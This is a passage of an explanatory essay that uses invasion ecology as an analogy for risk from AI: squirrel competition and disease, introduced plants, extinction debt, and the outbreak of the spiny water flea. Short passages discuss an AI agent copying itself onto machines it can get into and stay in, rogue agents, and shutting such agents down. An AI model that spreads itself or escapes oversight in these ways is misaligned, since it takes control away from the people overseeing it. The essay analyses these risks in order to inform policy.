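The new term describes diffusion, the spread of a population whose members move at random. The diffusion coefficient D₁, measured in square kilometres per year, is larger for animals that roam further.

A short argument gives the speed of the invasion. At the front, greys are so few that they don't crowd one another. If reds have little effect on them, their numbers multiply by e^(rt) in a time t. Meanwhile, random movement thins them out, and at a distance x from the release site it reduces their density by a factor of about e^(−x²/4Dt). The front lies roughly where growth makes up for the thinning:

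rt = x²/(4Dt), so x = 2√(rD) × t

The front therefore moves at a constant speed of 2√(rD). Ronald Fisher, and separately Andrei Kolmogorov and two colleagues, found this formula in 1937 while studying how an advantageous gene spreads. Because of the square root, a population must grow four times as fast to advance twice as fast.

Okubo and colleagues used data on litters and survival to estimate that greys had a growth rate r of 0.82 per year, so an uncrowded population would grow 2.27-fold in a year. They estimated 0.61 for reds. The diffusion coefficient was much harder to estimate. The movements of individual greys implied a value of at most 1.25 km² per year, which would give an advance of only about 2 km a year. They argued that these movements were mostly within woods, whereas the spread depended on squirrels moving from one wood to the next.

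They imagined woods of equal size, 10 km apart, each full at 10 greys per hectare. After a year, 10 greys become 22.7, so 12.7 have to leave. If these divide equally among four neighbouring woods, each wood receives about 3.2 per hectare, and they fill it in 1.4 years. Greys thus move 10 km every 1.4 years, which gives D = 10²/(4 × 1.4), or about 17.9 km² per year. The speed is then:

2√(0.82 × 17.9) ≈ 7.7 km per year

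The observed rate of advance in Norfolk was the same. Jonathan Reynolds mapped both species there in 5 km squares every year from 1960 to 1981. Mark Williamson and a colleague calculated from his maps that greys had advanced by 5 to 10 km a year, with a mean of 7.7 km.

This agreement is limited evidence for the formula, because the calculated speed depends on how far apart the woods are. A spacing of 5 km would give 3.8 km a year, and 20 km would give 15.3. Okubo and his colleagues thought 10 km reasonable, but it is also the spacing that makes the calculated speed match the observed one. Their formula is consistent with the advance in Norfolk, but it would not have predicted it. The speed also varied across Britain. In Scotland, greys spread over 800 square kilometres in 25 years. A circle of that area has a radius of 16 km, so they advanced only about 0.6 km a year on average.

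Reds do little to slow the greys in this model. A full population of reds multiplies the greys' speed by √(1 − α₁₂K₂/K₁), where α₁₂ is the competitive effect of one red on the greys, and K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities for greys and reds. Okubo and his colleagues used carrying capacities of 10 greys or 0.75 reds per hectare. If each red took the place of one grey (α₁₂ = 1), the greys would advance only about 4% more slowly than through woods with no squirrels.

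The formula is based only on the thinly populated edge of the invasion, so it can underestimate the invader's speed. In *Spreading speed and linear determinacy for two-species competition models*, Lewis, Li and Weinberger (2002) proved that it gives the right speed if the invader disperses widely enough compared with the native and the two interact weakly enough. The values in Okubo's published simulation meet these conditions, so the more serious doubt is about how squirrels really moved.

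People carried many grey squirrels to new parts of Britain. According to Discover Wildlife's *Grey squirrel spread is our fault*, geneticists found that Britain's greys form a patchwork of isolated, rather inbred populations, which they would not expect if the squirrels had spread as a single front. Aberdeen's greys are most closely related to those of Hampshire, about 700 km away. A front advancing 7.7 km a year would have taken about 90 years to cover that distance, but a person could carry squirrels that far in a day or two.

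Each such release starts another front, so greys spread across the country from many centres at once. Where long jumps are common enough, the invasion accelerates as outlying colonies start new colonies of their own. This may have happened with the oak processionary moth, a later arrival in England, which spread at about 1.7 km a year until 2014 and 6.2 km a year over the next five years. Weaker control or changes in the weather could also explain the change.

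For software, the formula has no sensible value of D. A 500-gigabyte file, which can hold a large AI model, takes about seven minutes to cross a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, whether the receiving machine is next door or on another continent. An AI agent copying itself would be limited by how many machines had enough memory and suitable chips, and by whether it could get into them and stay there. If H is the number of such machines, the number of copies, N, would grow more like dN/dt = rN(1 − N/H), which has no term for distance. Growth would be almost exponential while most of those machines were free, and would then stall, even if billions of weaker computers remained within reach.

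Software spreads more like the grey squirrels that landowners gave to one another than like those that walked to the next wood. Data centres occupy land and take time to build, but they don't spread gradually into neighbouring areas either. A company chooses a site for its power supply, land and permits, and its next site may be a thousand kilometres away.

### Food, breeding and squirrelpox

How fast grey squirrels spread does not explain why red squirrels disappeared. The formula for that speed barely includes the reds, so it would give much the same answer whether they starved, fell ill or left.

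Greys are likely to compete with reds because they eat many of the same tree seeds, weigh roughly twice as much and live at higher densities. In North America, greys live mainly in broadleaved forests, while a different species of red squirrel lives in the conifers. Britain's reds had evolved without a rival and used both kinds of forest. Greys have their greatest advantage in broadleaved forests, where most reds have disappeared.

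Biologists in northern England compared a wood that had only red squirrels with one that also had grey squirrels. The mixed wood had more food, yet slightly fewer reds, 0.26 per hectare compared with 0.29. Adult reds survived about equally well in both woods, and females bred at similar rates. But only 13% of juvenile reds joined the population in the mixed wood, compared with 50% in the wood with only reds. Too few young reds were settling in the mixed wood to replace the adults that died, but someone counting only adults would have seen almost no sign of harm from the greys.

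John Gurnell and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2004, using sites in Italy and England. Greys had little effect on how long adult reds remained, but fewer young reds joined the population where greys were dense. Fewer red females also bred where greys were present, which the comparison of the two English woods had not shown.

Red squirrels in Italy have declined where greys have spread, which is evidence that greys can displace reds without squirrelpox, the disease that later became central to the British case. *An Opportunistic Assessment of the Impact of Squirrelpox Disease Outbreaks* notes that the virus is absent from mainland Europe. Competition for food may not be the only cause of the Italian decline, because greys have passed on a parasitic worm that lowers the survival of infected reds.

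Red squirrels in Britain disappeared faster than competition alone seems to explain. *Ecological replacement of native red squirrels by invasive greys driven by disease* (Tompkins, White and Boots, 2003) modelled competition and squirrelpox together. The model reproduced the rate and pattern of the decline in Norfolk only when it included the virus as well as competition. Greys carry the virus with few or no symptoms, but it kills most infected reds.

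Earlier researchers had discounted the disease mainly because they rarely saw a sick squirrel. But a disease that kills quickly can be hard to spot. Most infected reds die within two weeks, according to Lancashire Wildlife Trust's *Reds at Risk*. If half of a population caught the virus over a year, at a steady rate, only about 2% would be ill on an average day. A surveyor could easily miss them, even if the wood was almost empty of reds a few years later.

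Field data support the model. *Disease threats posed by alien species*, which examined the decline in Cumbria, found that red populations fell 17 to 25 times faster in regions where greys carried the virus than where they did not. Those regions may differ in other ways, such as the type of woodland, so the virus may not explain the whole gap, but it very likely explains most of it. In Cumbria, the two species overlapped for only three or four years. At Formby, on the Merseyside coast, an outbreak had killed an estimated 80% of the reds by 2008.

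Ecologists call this apparent competition, in which one species harms another by supporting a disease or predator they share. An outbreak among reds alone might end when few were left to infect, but greys keep the virus circulating and can reintroduce it to reds.

Researchers still disagree somewhat about how much the virus matters. Okubo and his colleagues suggested that competition alone "could account for the observed displacement" across large regions. But *A discrete model for the growth and spread of the Scottish populations* (2023) cites their simulations as evidence that competition can't explain the rate of displacement, and says the reasons for the replacement are still unclear. *European red squirrel population dynamics driven by squirrelpox* points out that models of the disease generally assumed every exposed red would die, although later fieldwork showed that some survive. Most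 plausibly, greys would have displaced reds from many woods without the virus, but it made the process much faster.

Squirrelpox suggests that counting only what AI consumes could underestimate its effects. An ecologist who measured only how many acorns and hazelnuts greys ate would have badly underestimated how fast reds would disappear. Unlike the alcohol that stopped both of Gause's yeasts from growing, squirrelpox hardly affects the greys that spread it, so their numbers can keep growing while the reds die.

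Pollution from AI's power supply and fraud by AI agents are two by-products that could harm people more than machines. Agents could ruin the phone lines or payment systems people depend on by flooding them with fraud, while using very little electricity. Neither by-product is nearly as harmful as squirrelpox. The squirrel case shows that a newcomer can be dangerous even when niche overlap is low, but it gives no reason to think that AI must have a by-product that harmful.

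### Pine martens, trappers and the recovery of reds

The pine marten, a tree-climbing relative of the weasel, was widespread in Britain and Ireland until people killed most of them. Emma Sheehy and Colin Lawton reported in 2014 that where martens had recovered in Ireland, grey squirrels had become scarce and reds were returning. The Wildlife Society's *In united animal kingdom martens control invading squirrels* describes how Sheehy and other colleagues then tested this link in Scotland.

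Sheehy, Sutherland and colleagues (2018, *The enemy of my enemy is my friend*) used repeated detections of known martens to estimate how heavily martens used different places, then compared this with where each squirrel species lived. Greys were less likely to occupy places with more exposure to martens, while reds did better there. Sheehy and colleagues concluded that martens reverse the usual outcome of both competition for food and apparent competition.

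Pine martens eat red squirrels as well as greys, so they can help reds only by harming greys more. According to the Mammal Society, greys are less wary of martens because, unlike reds, they did not evolve alongside them.

Researchers surveyed Northern Ireland with camera traps three times between 2015 and 2020. Over those years, martens doubled in occurrence, greys halved and reds increased by more than a third, according to BirdGuides' *Northern Irish Red Squirrel recovery linked to Pine Martens*. This does not prove that martens caused the changes in squirrel populations, especially as conservationists were also helping reds. But the same pattern has appeared in Ireland and in Scotland, which makes coincidence unlikely.

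Pine martens may not help red squirrels everywhere. Greys do well in towns, where a woodland predator threatens them less. The outcome may also depend on what else martens have to eat. In *A temporal refuge from predation can change the outcome*, Slade, White and colleagues modelled a predator that switches between squirrels and its main prey. In the model, fluctuations in the main prey's numbers affected which squirrel species persisted. The British government is still monitoring whether martens will be as effective in England.

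Red squirrels can recover where pine martens live, even though they are the weaker competitor, because martens limit grey squirrels more. A law, a security team or another AI system could limit AI in a similar way, but it would have to affect AI more than people. A cap on data centres' electricity use would limit AI and leave homes supplied, whereas a general power cut would also hurt hospitals. AI systems built to find and shut down rogue agents might be the closest equivalent to a predator, but they would need chips and power themselves, and people would have to keep control of them too.

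On Anglesey, an island off north Wales, people removed the greys. By 1997 only 40 reds were left, all in one wood. Trappers spent 18 years clearing the greys, conservationists brought in more reds, and in October 2015 Anglesey was declared free of greys. It now has about 700 to 800 reds. The sea made this possible by keeping most new greys out. About 140,000 people signed a petition to stop the cull. Many more people use or admire AI systems than admire grey squirrels, so an attempt to remove AI systems would probably face much stronger opposition.

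On the mainland, trapping has to continue indefinitely because greys could quickly return if it stopped. Saving Scotland's Red Squirrels maintains a line of traps from coast to coast along the edge of the Highlands, funded by grants that typically last about two years. *Disease threats posed by alien species* estimated that stopping the decline of reds in Cumbria would require killing more than 60% of greys.

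The government credits control of greys with stopping the reds' range from shrinking in northern England, where volunteers did about 80% of the work reported in 2024. But Natural England's *England Red Squirrel Recovery Strategy* (2026), which compared 18 strategies over 25 years, found that reds have a high chance of dying out across mainland England under present policy. Suppressing greys throughout the country gives reds the best chance of a large recovery, but it would be expensive and probably unpopular.

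On Anglesey, people who were not competing for acorns protected the red squirrels by trapping the greys. In the comparison with AI, people are the native species, and no outside group would do the same for them. They would have to limit AI themselves, while they still controlled the power stations, chip factories and laws that make it possible.

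## Introduced plants, and how often competition causes extinction

Grey squirrels have replaced red squirrels across most of England, but the red squirrel as a species is not close to extinction, because it also lives in forests from Ireland to Japan. Plants are a good test of how often competition causes extinction, because people have moved thousands of plant species around the world, and plants harm one another mainly by taking light, water and nutrients.

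### Many introductions, few extinctions

New Zealand has about 2,065 native plant species. The New York Times (2008) reported that 2,069 introduced species now also spread there on their own, but that botanists had documented only three extinctions among the natives. The ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines, who published these figures, pointed out that the invasion had not led to a mass extinction of native plants.

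Worldwide figures look similar. *Widespread homogenization of plant communities in the Anthropocene*, a 2021 study, estimates that 10,138 plant species have naturalised outside their native range and that 1,065 have gone extinct. Nearly ten times as many plants have naturalised in a new region as have died out, even though the extinction count covers all causes, including farming and logging.

Mark Davis argued in 2003 that competition from introduced species is unlikely to be a common cause of extinction, and that habitat loss and predation do far more damage. In 2004, Jessica Gurevitch and Dianna Padilla questioned the case against introduced species more broadly. A native species often declines as an introduced one spreads, but ploughing or a new dam may cause both. They called the usual generalisation about alien species and extinction "too unspecific to be either accurate or useful".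 Downey and Richardson (2016) quote and dispute this judgement in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*.

Researchers disagree partly because they count differently. The International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List of threatened and extinct species gives no cause for many extinctions. In 2005, Miguel Clavero and Emili García-Berthou could find causes for only 170 of 680 extinct animal species. Invasive species were among the causes for 91 of them, which is 54% of the species with a known cause but only 13% of all 680.

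Later estimates also vary. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, a 2020 review, lists invasive species as one cause of extinction for 261 of 782 animals (about a third) and 39 of 153 plants (about a quarter). In 2023 IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, put the share at 60% of recorded extinctions, and reviews such as *Plant Invasions in Mountain Areas* now repeat around 60%. IPBES found that invasive species were the only cause in 16%. In most of the other cases, something else such as hunting or deforestation also contributed. About 90% of the extinctions that IPBES attributed mainly to invasive species happened on islands.

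### Predators, diseases and competitors

The 60% figure also counts natives that newcomers ate or infected, so even that figure doesn't show that competition is dangerous. The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War, probably in military cargo, and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. In the Society Islands, a predatory snail that officials released to control a farm pest eliminated dozens of native snail species from the wild. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* concludes that alien predators are far more likely than alien competitors to cause extinctions.

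The 39 extinct plants in that review had alien species of any kind among the causes, which can include goats and rabbits. In 2015, Downey and Richardson searched the Red List specifically for harm from alien plants. They found five extinct plants with alien plants as one listed cause, and no conclusive example with alien plants as the sole cause. The two counts come from different searches, so they aren't exactly comparable, but the difference suggests that being eaten has driven more plants extinct than being shaded out.

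Downey and Richardson explain that predators move around, search for their prey and kill quickly, whereas a plant that loses light or water to a neighbour may take years to die. It may also leave seeds in the soil, where some can last for centuries. To eliminate a native species, a competitor also has to beat it everywhere it lives. *P. caudatum* had no refuge in Gause's tubes, but a country has bogs, cliffs and poor soils where the newcomer may be the weaker competitor.

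Disease does not always cause extinction either. A fungus from Asia killed about four billion American chestnut trees in the first half of the twentieth century. The species survives, mostly as shoots that sprout from old roots and usually die before they can produce seed.

The extinctions on Guam are a poor precedent for the resource competition threat model because the snakes killed the birds directly. They would be a better precedent for AI systems attacking people, a different threat that needs different evidence.

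Extinctions are concentrated on islands, where species often have small ranges, little experience of predators and nowhere to retreat to. This pattern could be read as evidence either for or against the risk to humans from AI. Humans are among the most widespread mammals, which should make them hard to eliminate. But like island species, they have nowhere to retreat to if a competitor can operate over the whole planet.

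### How Mediterranean grasses took over California

Annual grasses and herbs from the Mediterranean have dominated nearly all of California's 9.2 million hectares of grassland since at least the middle of the nineteenth century. It was natural to assume that they were better competitors than the native plants.

Eric Seabloom, David Tilman and two colleagues tested this assumption in *Invasion, competitive dominance, and resource use* (2003) by sowing native perennials into southern California grassland dominated by invaders. The natives needed less light, less nitrate and less water from deep soil than the invaders did. In Tilman's terms, they had a lower R* for all three. Once established, the natives markedly reduced the invaders' numbers and seed production at different levels of nitrogen, water and disturbance.

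The natives had therefore lost most of their range to weaker competitors. Seabloom and his co-authors suggest that earlier disturbance had cleared the natives away, and that they could not return, despite their low R*, because they were now extremely rare and their seeds did not travel far.

Native wildflowers were also short of seed. *Competition, seed limitation, disturbance, and reestablishment of California native annual forbs* (Seabloom, Borer and colleagues, 2003) describes an experiment at the Sedgwick Reserve near Santa Barbara, where natives survive mainly on rocky outcrops of serpentine. Serpentine soil is poor in nutrients and rich in toxic metals, and the invaders grow badly on it. The researchers marked out 48 one-square-metre plots in the more fertile ground around the outcrops. They mowed some, mowed and burned others, and sowed half of them with two native wildflowers. Mowing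 and burning did not help the natives unless the researchers also added seed. A single sowing increased their numbers even among dense stands of invaders, and the effect was generally still visible four years later.

HilleRisLambers, Yelenik and colleagues (2010), in *California annual grass invaders*, tested what the original disturbance might have been. They grew five native annuals and six Mediterranean grasses in a cattle pasture, each species alone and all of them together, and fenced half of the plots. As a group, the natives drew down nitrogen, phosphorus, water and light about as far as the invaders did. The difference appeared when cattle could reach the plants:

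| Native share of the mixed plots | Without cattle | With cattle |
|---|---|---|
| Plant mass | 59% | 24.5% |
| Seed mass | 54.8% | 9.7% |

For annual plants, each species' share of the seed matters most, because next year's plants grow from that seed. In the fenced plots, the species that reduced nitrogen and light to the lowest levels did best, as R* theory predicts. In the grazed plots, R* did not predict which species did best. The Mediterranean grasses had evolved alongside livestock for more than 6,000 years, which may be why they coped better with grazing.

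HilleRisLambers and colleagues call the invaders passengers of change, not its drivers. Their experiment covered one pasture and one growing season, so it can't show what happened across California in the nineteenth century. Not all of the state's invaders are passengers, either. Some introduced perennial grasses have spread into intact native grassland and outcompeted similar natives there. But both sets of experiments suggest that an invader can dominate a landscape for 150 years without being the better competitor.

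AI could also be partly a passenger. If a government taxed wages much more heavily than machines, or exempted data centres from the planning rules that apply to housing, AI systems might displace people even where people could have done the work or used the land at lower cost. Changing the policy would then help, but perhaps only if governments did it early. In California, native plants often recover very little in the decades after cattle grazing ends. A town that had already lost its farms, skills and savings might also need more than a fair market to get them back.

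### Extinctions that may only be delayed

Ecologists may be counting extinctions too early, before some that are already inevitable under present conditions have happened. These pending extinctions are called an extinction debt. Benjamin Gilbert and Jonathan Levine looked for one in the same Californian landscape, where native plants survive as scattered populations on patches of poor soil.

The simplest model of scattered populations, which goes back to Richard Levins in 1969, shows how such a debt can arise. Let h be the fraction of sites where a plant can live and p the fraction where it does live. Occupied sites send seeds to empty ones at a rate set by c, and local populations die out at a rate e:

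dp/dt = cp(h − p) − ep

If h is greater than e/c, the plant persists and settles at p = h − e/c. If h is smaller, more local populations die out than seeds can replace, and the plant eventually disappears even if nobody destroys another site.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant can live at all of 1,000 sites, with c = 0.1 and e = 0.02 per year. It settles at 800 sites. An invader then takes over 700 sites, leaving the native plant in 240 of the other 300, and makes it harder for seeds to travel, so c falls to 0.03. The native plant now needs 667 usable sites to persist but has only 300. A century later it still occupies about 56 sites, so a botanist could easily find it. It drops below one site only after about 450 years. If people carried seeds between the remaining sites and brought c back to 0.1, the plant would survive at about 100 sites.

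Gilbert and Levine used a more detailed model with field measurements. According to Live Science, they planted plots of native species at Sedgwick, including one of the wildflowers from Seabloom's sowing experiment, and used the results to model the plants' long-term survival. Early results in Gilbert and Levine (2010), in *Transforming Landscapes*, showed that the invaders had isolated the natives. Before the invasion, small groups of natives between the best patches passed seeds along, though they could not have lasted on their own. Their decline cut some species' rate of colonising new patches by up to 90%. The best habitat, which yields up to three times as much seed as poor habitat, was also the most heavily invaded.

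The final paper, *Plant invasions and extinction debts* (2013), identified two ways the grasses push natives towards extinction. They shrink the refuges, which then produce less seed and lose their populations more often. They also make the ground between refuges harder to cross. Even where extinction was expected, it could take hundreds of years. Gilbert and Levine concluded that in many parts of the world too little time has passed since the invasions to see their full effect on native species.

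This is a serious reply to the low count in New Zealand, but the centuries-long delay before these Californian plants die out has been calculated, not observed. The model assumes that conditions stay as they are. The field results also partly conflict. Live Science reports that native seedlings generally did poorly among the invading grasses, while Seabloom and colleagues found that one sowing had lasting benefits. Both could be true if the sown plants survived for several years without fully replacing themselves. Published estimates of extinction debts from all causes run from 9% to 90% of the species now present, too wide a range to support a confident forecast.

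There may now be evidence of delayed extinctions on the Robinson Crusoe Islands, off Chile. *Strong indication of an extinction‐based saturation of the flora* (2018) compared two surveys of plants on one of the islands and found similar numbers of species per plot in both. This could mean that introduced plants are now replacing native ones instead of adding to them. Grazing animals may be adding to the damage, so the islands are not a clean test of competition.

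Downey and Richardson think that researchers should stop treating extinction as the only outcome worth counting. They describe six stages of decline:

1. A population loses more plants than it gains.
2. At least one population has no living plants left, though seeds remain in the soil.
3. At least one population has lost its seeds as well.
4. No living plants remain anywhere, but some seeds survive in the soil.
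5. The species is extinct in the wild and survives only in gardens or seed stores.
6. The species is extinct.

Introduced plants have pushed many native plants to the first two stages, and some to the third. In New Zealand, a study of the vine *Clematis vitalba* found that 24% of native plant species had disappeared from the invaded area within 26 years. The losses included 37% of the herbs but none of the tall trees, perhaps because a tree can live for centuries after its seedlings stop surviving. The national total of three extinctions doesn't include these local losses.

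Plants in decline can also recover. On Mauritius, two plants that nobody had recorded for more than 50 years reappeared after workers cleared the weeds. Downey and Richardson suggest that such work has prevented some extinctions, which would make introduced plants look less harmful than they are.

For people, the delay would come from long lifespans instead of seeds in the ground. A population can shrink slowly for decades while its cities still look full. If AI systems made housing and food so expensive that each generation had half as many children as the last, the population would fall from eight billion to one billion in three generations, even without starvation.

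### Does the more intelligent species win?

Some arguments for AI risk assume that more intelligent species tend to exterminate less intelligent ones. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reject this assumption in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. They point to the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, when the spread of land plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped cause a mass extinction. About three-quarters of all species died out, and many of them were probably more intelligent than plants.

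Richards and his co-authors, all AI researchers, say that species have driven others extinct in three ways: competing with them for resources, hunting or over-consuming them, and altering their climate or habitat. They argue that none of these applies to AI at present. People supply AI with its energy and chips, AI can't physically hunt anyone, and people decide how much carbon its power supply emits.

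The Devonian example supports the article's point about intelligence, but it also shows that harm doesn't require intelligence, as does a weed that displaces other plants. Critics of the article reply that humans are an exception to the pattern. People have brought rhinos close to extinction without particular malice towards them, using tools, vehicles and trade networks that take intelligence to create. Intelligence doesn't decide every contest between species, but a large enough difference in intelligence can matter a great deal.

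Richards and colleagues put more weight on AI's dependence on people. AI systems can't maintain themselves without miners, power-station crews and chip factories, so a superintelligent AI would presumably see that it needed people and try to preserve them. They therefore think mutualism is much more likely than competition. Only a fully automated economy could change this, and building one would take a long time and give people many chances to intervene. Critics answer that this dependence is temporary, and that companies and armies have strong reasons to end it. An AI system might also need people for decades while leaving them little control over their lives.

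Something can depend on people and still compete with them. Cattle depend on farmers for food and water, yet they eat grain that hungry people could have eaten, because people who buy beef can pay more for the grain. AI systems could depend completely on their owners and still leave other people short of electricity.

A group can also destroy what it depends on if no member gains by holding back. Newfoundland's fishing industry needed cod, but fleets caught so many that the stock had collapsed by 1992. A single superintelligent AI might avoid this mistake, but thousands of AI-run firms might repeat it because each would be trying to stay ahead of the others.

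The extinction of the Neanderthals might seem the closest precedent, but its cause is too disputed to show that superior ability leads to extinction. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans' spread into Europe. In 2016, William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki modelled this with competition equations in which a population's size and its level of culture, such as its toolmaking, affect each other. They found that a small group of modern humans could displace a larger Neanderthal population if its cultural advantage was big enough. Oren Kolodny and Feldman showed in 2017 that modern humans might have needed no advantage. In their model, the two groups are equally capable and chance decides which local populations die out, but migrants from Africa keep adding to the modern humans. Neanderthals eventually disappear because they have no such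 migrants to replace their losses. If Kolodny and Feldman are right, propagule pressure can explain the extinction without any difference in ability. Interbreeding complicates both accounts, because most people outside Africa still carry roughly 2% Neanderthal DNA.

### Survival with a much smaller share

When a stronger competitor arrives, native species often survive in the places that suit the newcomer least. *Plant communities in harsh sites are less invaded* reports that many Californian plants that were widespread before the invasion now find refuge on serpentine soils. If AI displaced people in a similar way, the most likely result would be a smaller or poorer human population living on the energy, land and water that the AI economy left over.

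Losing resources to AI could be a catastrophe for humans without causing their extinction. If the remaining resources could support only 5% of today's roughly eight billion people, the population would fall to about 400 million, roughly its size in the fifteenth century. Humans would still be one of the most numerous large mammals, but there would be 7.6 billion fewer of them, whether through early deaths or fewer births. The survivors might also have no realistic way to recover what earlier generations had.

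Serpentine soil protects native flowers because they tolerate it better than the invaders do. People may not have an equivalent refuge, since even a desert too dry for crops can hold solar panels and servers. Distance would also offer limited protection, because a farmer a thousand kilometres from the nearest data centre still pays the world price for fuel and fertiliser.

Unlike plants, people can own land, send one another food and pass laws that reserve a share of electricity and water for households. A refuge for people could therefore be a legal right instead of a place, though it would last only as long as someone could enforce it.

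Gilbert and Levine's results suggest that both the size of refuges and the links between them matter. A town that could grow its own food but not make antibiotics or parts for its water pumps might manage for years on what it had stored. If trade with other towns had stopped by the time those supplies ran out, the town could fail with nobody nearby to help or resettle it.

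## A water flea in Lake Mendota: sudden outbreak after years of low numbers

Grey squirrels and Mediterranean grasses spread visibly over decades, but other invasions seem to happen all at once. In 2009 the spiny water flea, a predatory crustacean about a centimetre long, went from almost undetectable to many billions in Lake Mendota, beside Madison, Wisconsin. It had probably lived there unnoticed for years.

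The spiny water flea harms native animals mainly by eating them, so this case is not evidence about competition for resources. It is still useful because biologists have studied Lake Mendota closely enough to work out much of what happened before the outbreak.

### Present before anyone noticed

Spiny water fleas are native to Europe and Asia. They reached North America's Great Lakes in the 1980s, probably in ships' ballast water, and later spread to smaller lakes. *The Invasion Ecology of Sleeper Populations* (Spear, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) describes how students on a class trip found them in Mendota in September 2009, when they pulled up hundreds in a net. The find was a surprise because a research programme had sampled the lake's zooplankton (small drifting animals) every two weeks in the ice-free season since 1976.

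In *Outbreak of an undetected invasive species triggered by a climate anomaly*, Walsh, Munoz and Vander Zanden (2016) looked for earlier traces. The programme had stored half of its samples without counting them, and one from October 2008 contained two spiny water fleas. The researchers also searched a core of mud from the deepest part of the lake for the animals' tail spines, which preserve well. The oldest layer with a spine dated from 1994, give or take five years. Spines became much more common in a layer from about 2009.

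The two animals from 2008 are firmer evidence than the spines, though they date the arrival to only a year before the outbreak. Spines can end up in older layers when mud mixes or a coring tube drags material downwards. *Characterizing Spiny Water Flea Impacts Using Sediment Records*, from the Minnesota research centre MAISRC, describes two lakes where mud from the early 1900s seemed to contain the species, about a century before anyone saw it in the water. But researchers found no trace of it in older cores from one of the lakes, collected before the first sighting, and they now advise caution in using cores to date an arrival. The gap in Mendota is much shorter and easier to believe, but the 1994 date could still be too early.

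The nets missed the water fleas, which is not very surprising in a lake this large. Walsh and colleagues put the detection limit at 0.7 animals per cubic metre, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) gives the lake's volume as roughly 500 million cubic metres. Up to about 350 million water fleas could therefore have lived there below that limit. Spear and colleagues report that the population may have gone undetected in as many as 200 samplings.

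### The cool summer of 2009

Lake Mendota is usually too warm for spiny water fleas. The surface passes 25°C in most summers, which slows their development, and they can't retreat to the cool water at the bottom because it has almost no oxygen by then. The population often crashes in midsummer and recovers partly from resting eggs, which can survive in the mud for up to three years.

July 2009 was the coolest in Madison since at least 1895, with an average air temperature of 18.7°C instead of the usual 21.9°C. The lake's surface never passed 25°C. The bottom had also warmed early that spring, which would have made the eggs hatch about a month sooner than in other cool years.

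Walsh and colleagues built a population model to test whether this weather could explain the outbreak. In the model, the stock of eggs grows in years when July air averages less than about 22°C and shrinks in hotter years. An average July is almost exactly at that threshold, so a small population tends to stay small. In 2009, the modelled stock of eggs grew to about 14 times its previous size. In the real lake, the water fleas reached 300 per cubic metre that autumn.

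The model fits the outbreak better than the population's seasonal changes. It predicts large numbers in early summer that nobody observed, and in 2012 the real population almost vanished until October. There was also no outbreak in four earlier years when the lake stayed below 25°C, perhaps because the eggs hatched later. Temperature also affects the fish that eat water fleas, and more water fleas may have kept arriving from Lake Michigan, 120 km away. The cool summer is the most likely trigger, but one outbreak isn't enough evidence to rule out other contributing factors.

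### From water fleas to murky water

Spiny water fleas eat *Daphnia pulicaria*, a smaller native crustacean that keeps the lake clear by grazing on algae. Walsh, Carpenter and Vander Zanden (2016), in *Invasive species triggers a massive loss of ecosystem services*, compared the years before and after the outbreak. The total mass of *D. pulicaria* fell by 60%, and visibility into the water fell by 0.9 metres. Until 2009, the clear period in spring regularly lasted more than 40 days, but in several later years it came late and was less marked.

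Phosphorus from farm runoff feeds algae in the lake, but the supply had not clearly changed. The total mass of grazing animals rose by 17%, because other grazers multiplied as *D. pulicaria* declined. These others filter algae less efficiently, so the water became murkier, and measuring only the total mass of grazers would have missed this damage.

There is no practical way to remove the water fleas, so restoring the lost clarity would mean reducing the algae instead. Walsh and colleagues used a statistical model of the lake to estimate that this would require cutting the phosphorus entering it by 71%. The cut would cost between $86.5 million and $163 million over 20 years. An earlier survey suggests that local households would pay about $140 million for one metre of clarity, so the lost clarity was worth roughly as much as it would cost to restore. By comparison, letting ocean-going ships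 into the Great Lakes, the route by which most of the lakes' recent invaders arrived, saves about $55 million a year in transport costs.

The 71% figure is less certain than it looks, because the model fitted the data only slightly worse when the researchers removed the effect of *D. pulicaria* on water clarity. These data alone don't give a good estimate of that effect. Earlier research on the same lake also found the link, though, so there is little doubt that it exists.

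The lake has not recovered. Clean Lakes Alliance's *State of the Lakes* (2026) reports that Mendota and the four other lakes in its chain all fail water quality standards. Spiny water fleas are only part of the reason, since farms polluted Mendota long before 2009 and zebra mussels invaded it in 2015.

### How common are long delays?

A lag phase is a period in which an introduced population stays small before it expands. Robeck, Essl and colleagues (2024), in *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase*, used dated specimens from nine regions to look for lags in more than 5,700 plant invasions. They found a lag in about 35% of them, fewer than writers on invasions had often suggested. The lags lasted 40 years on average, and the longest, for the sycamore tree in the United Kingdom, lasted 320 years.

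Among plants that had invaded more than one of these regions, 58% had a lag in some regions but not in others. A plant that has stayed rare in one country may therefore spread at once in another.

Birds show similar delays. Volunteers in Hawaii count birds every Christmas, and their records show lags of 10 to 38 years in 14 of 17 introduced species. After the lag, these birds took only about eight years on average to reach peak numbers.

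Kelly, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2021), in *Population growth lags in introduced species*, asked whether populations of introduced deer, sheep and other hoofed mammals had grown more slowly than their biology allowed. On St Matthew Island in Alaska, 29 reindeer became 6,000 in 19 years, doubling every 2.5 years, which is close to the fastest rate possible. On South Georgia, reindeer took 5.6 years to double, though they could have doubled in 2.4. Kelly and colleagues classed 17 of 36 populations as lagging. But 28 of their 33 sources gave only two counts, which is too few to tell a long delay followed by a surge from growth that was slow throughout.

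Spear and colleagues call an established population a sleeper if it stays small and harmless but could become invasive when its environment changes. Policies that stop new arrivals do little about a population that is already there. California officials responded to repeated outbreaks of fruit flies by restricting shipping because they assumed each outbreak was a new introduction. Later analysis suggested that the flies had been breeding in the state all along.

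### Four ways a quiet population can surge

#### Steady growth that nobody can see

A population that doubles at a constant rate can seem to explode without crossing any threshold. Suppose a single spiny water flea arrives in Lake Mendota. Its descendants need about 28 doublings to reach 350 million, where nets begin to detect them, and fewer than nine more to reach the 2009 peak:

- log₂(350,000,000) ≈ 28.4 doublings before detection
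- log₂(300/0.7) ≈ 8.7 doublings from detection to the peak

If the water flea population doubled once a year, biologists would find no fleas for 28 years, and then the fleas would fill the lake over the next nine. About three-quarters of the doublings would have happened before anyone could measure the population.

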